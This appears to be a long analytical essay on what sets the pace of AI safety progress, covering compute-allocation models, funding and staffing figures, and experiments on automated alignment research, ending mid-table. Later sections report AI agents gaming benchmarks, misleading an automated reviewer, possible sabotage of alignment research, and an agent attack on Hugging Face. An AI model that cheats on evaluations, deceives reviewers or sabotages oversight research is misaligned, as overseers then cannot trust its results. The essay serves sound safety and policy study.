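Gan makes safety research one of three uses of a developer's computing power, or compute. The other two are capability research and serving customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

a × σ(F) × y(q).

The factor a is the unknown productivity of safety research. The factor σ(F) lets research become easier or harder as frontier capability, F, rises. The last factor, y(q), depends on q, the share of compute that goes to safety research. In Gan's numerical scenario the usual share is 5 percent, and

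y(q) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(q/0.05).

The first half of learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, a company learns something by watching the models it has already deployed. The second half does need dedicated compute, and each additional unit adds less learning than the one before.

| Share of compute for safety research | Speed of learning, compared with usual |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
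| 20% | 1.50 |
| 55% | 2.16 |
| 100% | 2.74 |

A company that put all its compute into safety research would be using twenty times as much compute for it, but would learn only 2.74 times as fast. The industry therefore has some control over the pace of safety, but less than the twentyfold rise suggests. Gan assumed that half of learning depends on compute and that this half speeds up with the square root of compute, but nobody has measured either. If all of learning depended on compute and there were no diminishing returns, the same company would learn twenty times as fast.

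In the equation, strong models can help with safety research through σ(F), but Gan holds σ constant in the numerical scenario. Learning also depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount, so a company that keeps its share at 5 percent learns no faster even though compute doubles every six months. With a constant share, safety advances at a constant rate, much as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The same is true in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where competing companies choose how much capability research to do while their safety effort is fixed.

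The effect of a pause depends on how developers use the freed compute. If a company moves its capability research into safety, the safety share rises from 5 to 55 percent and learning more than doubles. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, learning falls by half. If the rise in Fudenberg and Koh's threshold sped up or slowed down in the same proportions, the two-year pause in the example with g = 0.5 would last eleven months in the first case and four years in the second. The probability of catastrophe, including the race, would be 7 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. An agreement that stopped capability research but left the freed compute unregulated could therefore lose much of its value. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries that pause continue their safety research, and a verified promise to do more of it together makes their agreement last longer.

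Pausing has a benefit in Gan's model that it lacks in Fudenberg and Koh's, because compute grows during the pause. After a one-year pause, a company has four times as much compute. It can then follow its original development path, one year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research, so learning can stay fast after development resumes.

Developers can also speed up safety progress without delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources of compute for more safety research. If the compute comes from customers, every new capability arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later. This gives knowledge more time to build up before each one, but people are exposed to existing systems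 for longer.

Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research. The better source depends on how much customers gain when the frontier is finished and capability research no longer needs its compute. If companies can quickly turn that compute over to customers, delay loses customers a lot, and the compute for safety should come from the customers' share. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. A regulator who could only set a speed limit would be unable to move compute from customers to safety. In the race-then-pause example, raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent would raise g from 0.5 to 0.75 if the threshold sped up in proportion. The firms could race for the same two years, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 9.5 to 3.3 percent.

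Gan also considers safety work that advances capabilities, which makes the two harder to keep separate. Suppose safety progresses at g = 0.5 units a year, and each unit of progress also raises capabilities by 0.3 units, even when firms do no capability research. During a pause, the gap between capabilities and the safety threshold would shrink by 0.35 units a year instead of 0.5, so closing a gap of one unit would take 2.9 years.

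Slowing down doesn't always help when safety advances with time. Suppose that systems at every level of capability are equally dangerous, that new systems add no risk of their own, and that the danger ends when development is complete. With a constant safety share, each extra month of development then just adds a month of danger. At an unprotected hazard of 2 percent a month and Gan's usual rate of learning, the probability of catastrophe is 17 percent if development takes 18 months and 18 percent if it takes 24. Delay can reduce the risk only if later systems are more dangerous than earlier ones, or if each advance carries some danger, because the knowledge gained in the extra months can then reduce those dangers.

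### When technology and wealth bring protection

Economists who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, often use models in which society chooses between growth and safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two such models, by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). In both, inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. As people become richer, they accept slower growth in exchange for a better chance of survival.

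People do this because extra consumption matters less to the rich, while survival matters at least as much. Suppose the value of a year of life is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption and a value of zero is no better than death. At C = 2, giving up a tenth of consumption reduces the value of life by 11 percent, so a person would do it only to avoid a risk of death of at least 11 percent. At C = 20, it reduces the value of life by 0.6 percent, so a person would do it to avoid a risk as small as 0.6 percent.

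*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes Aschenbrenner's model, in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the stock of safety goods. In the simplest case, the hazard is proportional to consumption divided by safety goods, so it falls only if safety goods grow faster than consumption.

Aschenbrenner (2020) finds that, under moderate assumptions, risk first rises and then falls as society gets richer. This is a Kuznets curve, which economists know from studies of pollution. Faster growth initially raises the risk but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In later joint work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when some existing technology is dangerous, technological development brings technical solutions sooner and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore typically positive and may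 be high.

For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year until incomes have quadrupled, after which people pay to remove it. At 2 percent annual growth, incomes take 70 years to quadruple, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe is about 7 percent. At 20 percent growth, they take less than eight years, and the probability is below 1 percent. But if the faster growth also made each year ten times as dangerous, the probability would again be about 7 percent.

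This argument doesn't transfer easily to an AI race. An earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper applies the claim to acceleration that affects all sectors equally, including protective technology. A race in AI capabilities may speed up the dangerous technology alone. Also, at 2 percent annual growth, incomes rise by only about 10 percent in five years, so rising wealth could matter during a race only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster. Growiec and Prettner think full automation could bring growth towards 20 or 30 percent a year.

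Someone must also turn the willingness to pay for safety into protection, and Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent this. They also describe an AI that runs the economy with goals that became fixed before anyone noticed that growth was raising the risk. If the AI never invests in safety goods, the hazard keeps rising with consumption and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

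Growiec and Prettner ask how much a benevolent planner, deciding for all of humanity, would pay to remove the risk from AI. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were small. They conclude that the world spends far too little on alignment. But the people who decide may be a few company heads and politicians who are less cautious than the planner, or who feel forced by rivals to take the risk. In that case, the amount society should be willing to pay is a poor guide to what developers will spend.

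Their formula for the risk also shows that the kind of safety work matters. Catastrophe requires that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives and takes over the main decisions. The AI must then either have harmful goals from the start or develop them later and resist correction. If each of these four probabilities is one half, the total risk is 19 percent. Halving only the chance of harmful goals at the start would reduce it to 16 percent. Also halving the chance that the AI develops them later and resists correction would reduce it to 11 percent. Spending on one part of the problem may therefore leave most of the risk in place, just as raising one threshold does nothing while a lower one sets the limit.

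### Which conclusions survive

The table compares Fudenberg and Koh's main conclusions with what happens under each alternative. The second, third and fourth rows refer to the illustrations above.

| What determines the pace of safety | Does a pause restore safety? | Does endless racing make catastrophe certain? | Is slower development safer? | Can rivals keep a safe pace unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
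| Nothing the firms do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hazard is high enough |
| Speed of capability growth | Yes, but slowly; never if g₀ = 0 | Yes, unless g₀ + s is at least 1 | Yes, unless s is above 1 | Only at a higher hazard |
| Level of capability | Yes, and faster after a race | No | Yes, in the example | Pacing is worth barely more than racing |
| Racing drains safety work | Yes, faster than the race suggests | Yes | Yes | At a lower hazard |
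| Share of compute (Gan) | Danger shrinks but never reaches zero | Only if safety fails to gain on capabilities | Not if all systems are equally dangerous | Rivals do not choose their safety effort |
| Technology and wealth (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | No | Not always | Only above the risk-minimising growth rate | The model has no rival firms |

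## Whether safety effort responds to money, rivalry and accidents

Evidence can partly settle which row of that table describes the real industry. If safety advances at a rate that no developer changes, the effort behind it should stay much the same when funders give more, competition increases or an accident happens. Effort is easier to observe than the safety threshold, but it consists of inputs such as money, staff and computing power, and doubling them may not make the threshold rise twice as fast, or any faster. Finding that these inputs never change would strongly support Fudenberg and Koh's premise. Finding that they do change would count against it only if the threshold's rate of increase changed as a result.

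### Money, people and papers

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Other funders are growing too. The table uses the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

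| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not published a list of them by November. Among the eight funders that gave money in 2025, giving is expected to increase about two and a half times.

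This growth depends on few people. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have long been in the field. Public concern about AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

Public money is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers, so some of this money is private. The institute, set up in 2023, had roughly 75 people working on AI safety in 2025, and the European AI Office, set up in 2024, had roughly 50.

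Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, about 620 on technical research and 490 on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was about 400, which implies growth of 40 percent a year, though the later count may be higher partly because the search was more thorough. The number of technical staff has grown at a trend rate of 21 percent a year since 2010.

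These numbers come from lists of organisations and guesses at their staff size, mostly based on their websites. They miss many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. They also include some people whose work has little to do with advanced AI. The count ends in September 2025, so it does not capture the effects of funding in 2026.

Safety publications have grown faster than safety staff. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023 and 6.1 percent in 2025. In 2026 their share at ICLR and ICML was 8.3 percent. These figures come from a language model that sorted nearly 56,000 papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and related subjects such as fairness is blurry. The figures also leave out reports, preprints and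 blog posts, where much safety work appears.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from researchers outside the organisations that safety funders support, so philanthropy alone doesn't explain it.

### What companies disclose

Companies publish much less about their own safety effort. Anthropic has disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Aditya Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The real share may be higher, because Anthropic classed work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally. Soni also reports that safety's share was 12 percent in research carried out by AI itself. But EconoTimes'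 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12 percent as AI-driven work's share of all research compute, so the figure is too uncertain to use.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. This is a loose estimate, since the week may not have been typical and some internal use isn't research.

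In the first half of 2025 the same spending was about $1.2 billion. If the safety share had stayed at 6 percent, spending on safety compute would have risen almost fivefold in a year without any decision to give safety a higher priority. But Anthropic has published figures for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether the share rose or fell.

Promises about compute are also hard to check. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Because the pledge covered only that compute, OpenAI could keep it while safety's share of a growing total fell. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Regulators trying to enforce such a share would have difficulty telling safety research from capability research.

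### Why the money came

Philanthropists are not among the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If they triple their giving for their own reasons, the safety speed may no longer be constant, but it is still exogenous because no developer has changed it.

Coefficient Giving's reasons for giving faster, however, have a lot to do with developers. One is that the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of frontier companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's success. Racing therefore attracts money for safety, which could make the threshold rise faster when capabilities do, as in the positive spillover described earlier.

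This spillover would be delayed, because grants take time to produce research. Suppose firms race for two years at g = 0.5, and the alarm they cause leads to new funding that raises g to 0.7 only when the race is over. They still end the race one unit above the threshold. The funding comes too late to make the race safer, but it shortens the pause that follows from two years to 17 months.

### After an accident

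Companies can move staff quickly after a scare. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Soni reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish regular reports on such behaviour. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. The inspectors would look for security risks that arise before a model is released, such as an AI agent getting data out of its test environment.

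These responses take money or engineering time, which is evidence against the idea that safety effort continues regardless of events. They also suggest a self-correcting effect that Fudenberg and Koh's model lacks. If small accidents lead companies to work harder on safety, g rises when firms are in danger.

But most of these measures improve security or reporting. Product engineers can move to security work fairly quickly because much of it resembles their previous work, but few could move to alignment research. If poor control of the systems' aims sets the lowest threshold, better security may not raise X at all. It is also too early to know whether the extra effort will last once memories of the attack fade.

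### What competition does

Competition can increase safety effort as well as reduce it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this claim and gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the method but worries that candidates might name a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

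The evidence that companies have loosened their commitments is firmer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced public safety roadmaps and risk reports, so not every change loosened the policy.

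A pledge to pause directly limits how fast a company develops AI, not how fast the safety threshold rises, but it can still affect safety work. A company that must wait for adequate safeguards loses sales for every month they are late, so it has a commercial reason to pay for them. That reason is weaker without the pledge, because late safeguards no longer delay the company's products.

Anthropic describes the same pressure in the filings for its stock-market listing. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), the company told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, that its returns are unclear, and that the company needs to keep releasing new models to remain competitive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from the filing that Anthropic will limit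 the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does.

Companies promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz writes that they are letting evaluators in but withholding some of that access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic expects its figures, including how it divides compute, to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace. If coordination moves more compute to safety research, g rises when firms stop racing, as in the case where racing takes resources away from safety work. This is only an expectation, but Anthropic decides how to divide its own compute.

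### Scarce people

The strongest argument for a nearly fixed pace is that money arrives faster than people who can use it well. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving argued that most of the money philanthropists hoped to give was held up because very few people could find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, so leaving one post empty usually meant that millions went unspent for another year. Recent graduates could do some of the work, but only if there were enough senior staff to manage them.

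The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who hand out millions after a month or two. The grantmaker replied that some groups wanted money from other donors, that some extra spending fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that other groups were waiting for someone to review them. The grantmaker thus conceded that many organisations could do some good with more money, though the good might be small relative to the cost.

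This shortage eased within months. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and needed only one more person to approve a typical grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety research. Staff time was still its main limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its estimated range. The head of the company that runs the fund admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays.

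Grants lead to larger teams. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a safety research organisation's plans to expand its technical staff with funding committed in 2025, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity. But some of the money goes to higher salaries to compete for talent. If an organisation's budget doubles and average pay rises by 40 percent, it can employ only 43 percent more people. Hiring a senior researcher from another safety team also doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

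Training new senior researchers takes longer than approving a grant. Suppose a field has 100 of them, each can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes three years. The field will have 300 senior researchers after three years and 900 after six, so it grows 44 percent a year however much money comes in. The number of researchers added each year keeps rising, so X would speed up unless each new researcher contributed less than the one before. A shortage of mentors can therefore make the pace of safety exogenous without making it constant.

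### Work that takes its own time

Some safety work has to be done in sequence. Researchers may need to train a model, find out how it fails and design a remedy before they can test the remedy on the next model. Extra teams can try more remedies at once, but they still have to wait for the next model to be trained.

Suppose the next safety advance requires 12 months of sequential steps and 24 months of work that teams can divide equally.

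| Teams | Time needed | Speed compared with one team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 1.0 |
| 2 | 24 months | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 months | 2.0 |
| 8 | 15 months | 2.4 |
| No limit | 12 months | 3.0 |

Here the first doubling of effort raises the speed by 50%, while going from four teams to eight raises it by only 20%. Multiplying the budget of a field that is already large could therefore have little effect on g. Nobody has measured how much of safety research has to be done in sequence, so it is unknown whether the field is at that stage.

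Binding laws take longer still. Amodei testified in favour of AI regulation before a US Senate committee in July 2023, and in November 2026 he was offering what he called an early outline of possible frontier legislation. California and other states have acted in the meantime, but a federal law based on his five principles would still have to go through Congress. A voluntary agreement can come much faster. Amodei called for embedded evaluators across the industry on 12 September, and the White House accord recommending similar steps followed the same month. But if safety depends on rules that companies cannot abandon when competition gets tougher, the relevant timetable is the slower one for legislation.

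### How long the premise holds

Assuming that no developer changes the speed of safety progress is a fair approximation over a few months. Companies can redirect engineers and chips within weeks, but the resulting research usually takes longer, and adding new researchers takes longer still. For laws and public institutions, the approximation may hold for several years.

The assumption of a fixed rate is hard to defend for technical research over two or three years. Funding has grown severalfold since 2024, and safety's share of conference papers rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026. This growth very likely had some effect on X, although the number of papers is a poor measure of how much. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only nine about control, which means preventing harm from AI systems even if they are trying to cause it. If a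 neglected subject such as control is what limits X, growth in other subjects helps little.

The model assumes that the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, but its firms look further ahead than that assumption can be trusted. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if one unit of time is a decade, nearly half the value of pacing comes from profits more than three years away. Firms deciding whether to pace would therefore need to predict how safety effort will respond to their actions, as well as observe how fast safety is advancing now.

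Whether g stays constant also depends on how fast capability research gains resources. Funders that gave money in 2025 expect to give about two and a half times as much in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. These are different kinds of input, and neither converts directly into progress, so comparing them doesn't show whether g is rising or falling.

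## Whether stronger AI speeds up safety research

Safety research can also speed up without extra money or staff if AI does part of the work. The rate at which the safety threshold rises then depends on how capable the best models are, so developers change that rate whenever they improve those models. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether its models, which already help to build their successors, can help alignment researchers as much.

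For some time, AI companies have counted on stronger AI to speed up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind also expects AI to improve human oversight, and perhaps to replace some of it.

### How much faster safety research would have to go

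To keep g from falling, AI must speed up safety research at least as much as capability research. But even an equal speed-up makes D, the distance above the safety threshold, grow faster during a race. At g = 0.6, doubling both speeds raises the growth of D from 0.4 to 0.8 a month in the old units. With capability research twice as fast, safety research would have to go 2.7 times as fast as before to hold that growth at 0.4, and 3.3 times as fast for the threshold to keep up with racing firms.

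Doubling both speeds would still help firms that stop at a chosen level of capability. Firms that want twelve more units of capability would race for six months instead of twelve, then pause for four months instead of eight. They would climb just as far above the threshold but spend half as long above it, so the cumulative hazard would halve. But firms that race for a fixed number of months would climb twice as far above the threshold, and with a linear hazard the cumulative hazard would double.

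The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose AI does its part ten times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. If AI can take over 80 percent of capability research, a project that used to take 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so the research goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI can take over only half of safety research, a 100-day project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even a much faster AI could not more than double the speed of safety research, because people would still need 50 days for their half. Since safety research speeds up less than capability research, g falls from 0.6 to about 0.31.

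### Failures that benchmarks can measure

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from problems where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, a score of 0.5 means the agents' model is right 70 percent of the time.

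Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The researchers also understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than inventing them would have taken.

The gains did not always carry over to other settings. Agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 may partly reflect methods that happened to suit the test. The best method, developed on a task about judging chat replies, also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the model improved by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the model, and they haven't ruled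 out that a better attempt would work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment on ten kinds of failure. Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new one limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

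| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
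| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

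They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score).

A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent has closed half of its gap to 100 percent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. With only two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other would give a score of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method's overall score is zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

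The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all settings, the methods also reduced the failure in conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported in March that an earlier agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. All of these experiments come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

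For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

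The comparison favours the agents, which could learn from their failed attempts. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest people could choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the results.

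The agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas, but they still depended on earlier human research. In one test on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap when given a literature survey and 20.7 percent without one, though each version ran only once. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98 percent were variations on one known approach. Agents may therefore do worse on problems that people have hardly studied.

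A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the threshold because a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought Opus's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent. The released version of Opus, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

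If this worked across larger gaps, developers could use models they can already run safely to raise the threshold above those models' level. But the gap here was only two points, and Opus had already received some alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures and was also the measure Sonnet 5 was optimizing.

Chen and colleagues do not know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because the hardest failures take longer to observe. An agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after three days of work, only ten tests can be run one after another in a month.

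### Research without a score to improve

Much research has no agreed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The papers' findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, specialised chips and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers behind the original paper then reviewed the result.

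The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach, though they ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Repeating one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software produced nearly all the same failures.

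Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The result doesn't by itself mean that g will fall, because capability research also needs judgement about what to try and when to give up. It matters for g if safety research involves more work of this kind than capability research does. In the two Anthropic experiments, people had already decided what to measure and had made each attempt quick and inexpensive to run. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, now that agents can propose and try out methods.

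### Why automated safety work is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capability research does. A task is fuzzy if success has no clear definition and reasonable experts may disagree. It is crisp if experts can verify the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results show about the system they care about.

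Researchers must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose they think a model has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. An aligned model always passes their tests, while a misaligned one has a 20 percent chance of passing each test. If the model passes three independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.8 percent. But if the tests share a flaw, so that a misaligned model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to 17 percent. Researchers who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about twenty, even though each test result was correct.

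Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. When an agent is trained to satisfy human reviewers, it can keep making the errors they miss. If reviewers catch 90 of its 100 errors and training removes those 90, its work looks flawless to them but still contains ten errors. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being examined that it is in a test. Agents built from the same model can share blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers. Eventually, the agents' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

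In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment, developers might rely on a mistaken result and deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices. The threshold would then appear to rise faster than it does, and firms that tried to keep pace with the apparent threshold would drift above the actual one.

Careful checking would reduce this danger, but people could then become the bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready for alignment research, because researchers can't yet predict reliably when a skill will carry over, and they can't yet combine the checked parts into a sound overall judgement.

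The argument so far assumes that the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone, but a misaligned agent could sabotage the research, for example by hiding signs that its successor shares its aims. Even agents with no such plan sometimes cheat. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents worked out correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found.

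Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about its method. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. That is encouraging, although the count includes only the cheating they detected, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. Anthropic found separately that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern for any plan to use large teams of agents for safety research.

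### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Better models also score higher on many safety tests, which might suggest that capability progress raises the threshold without any separate safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this link. The researchers combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in benchmark results. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they have no consistent relationship.

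| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in longer conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
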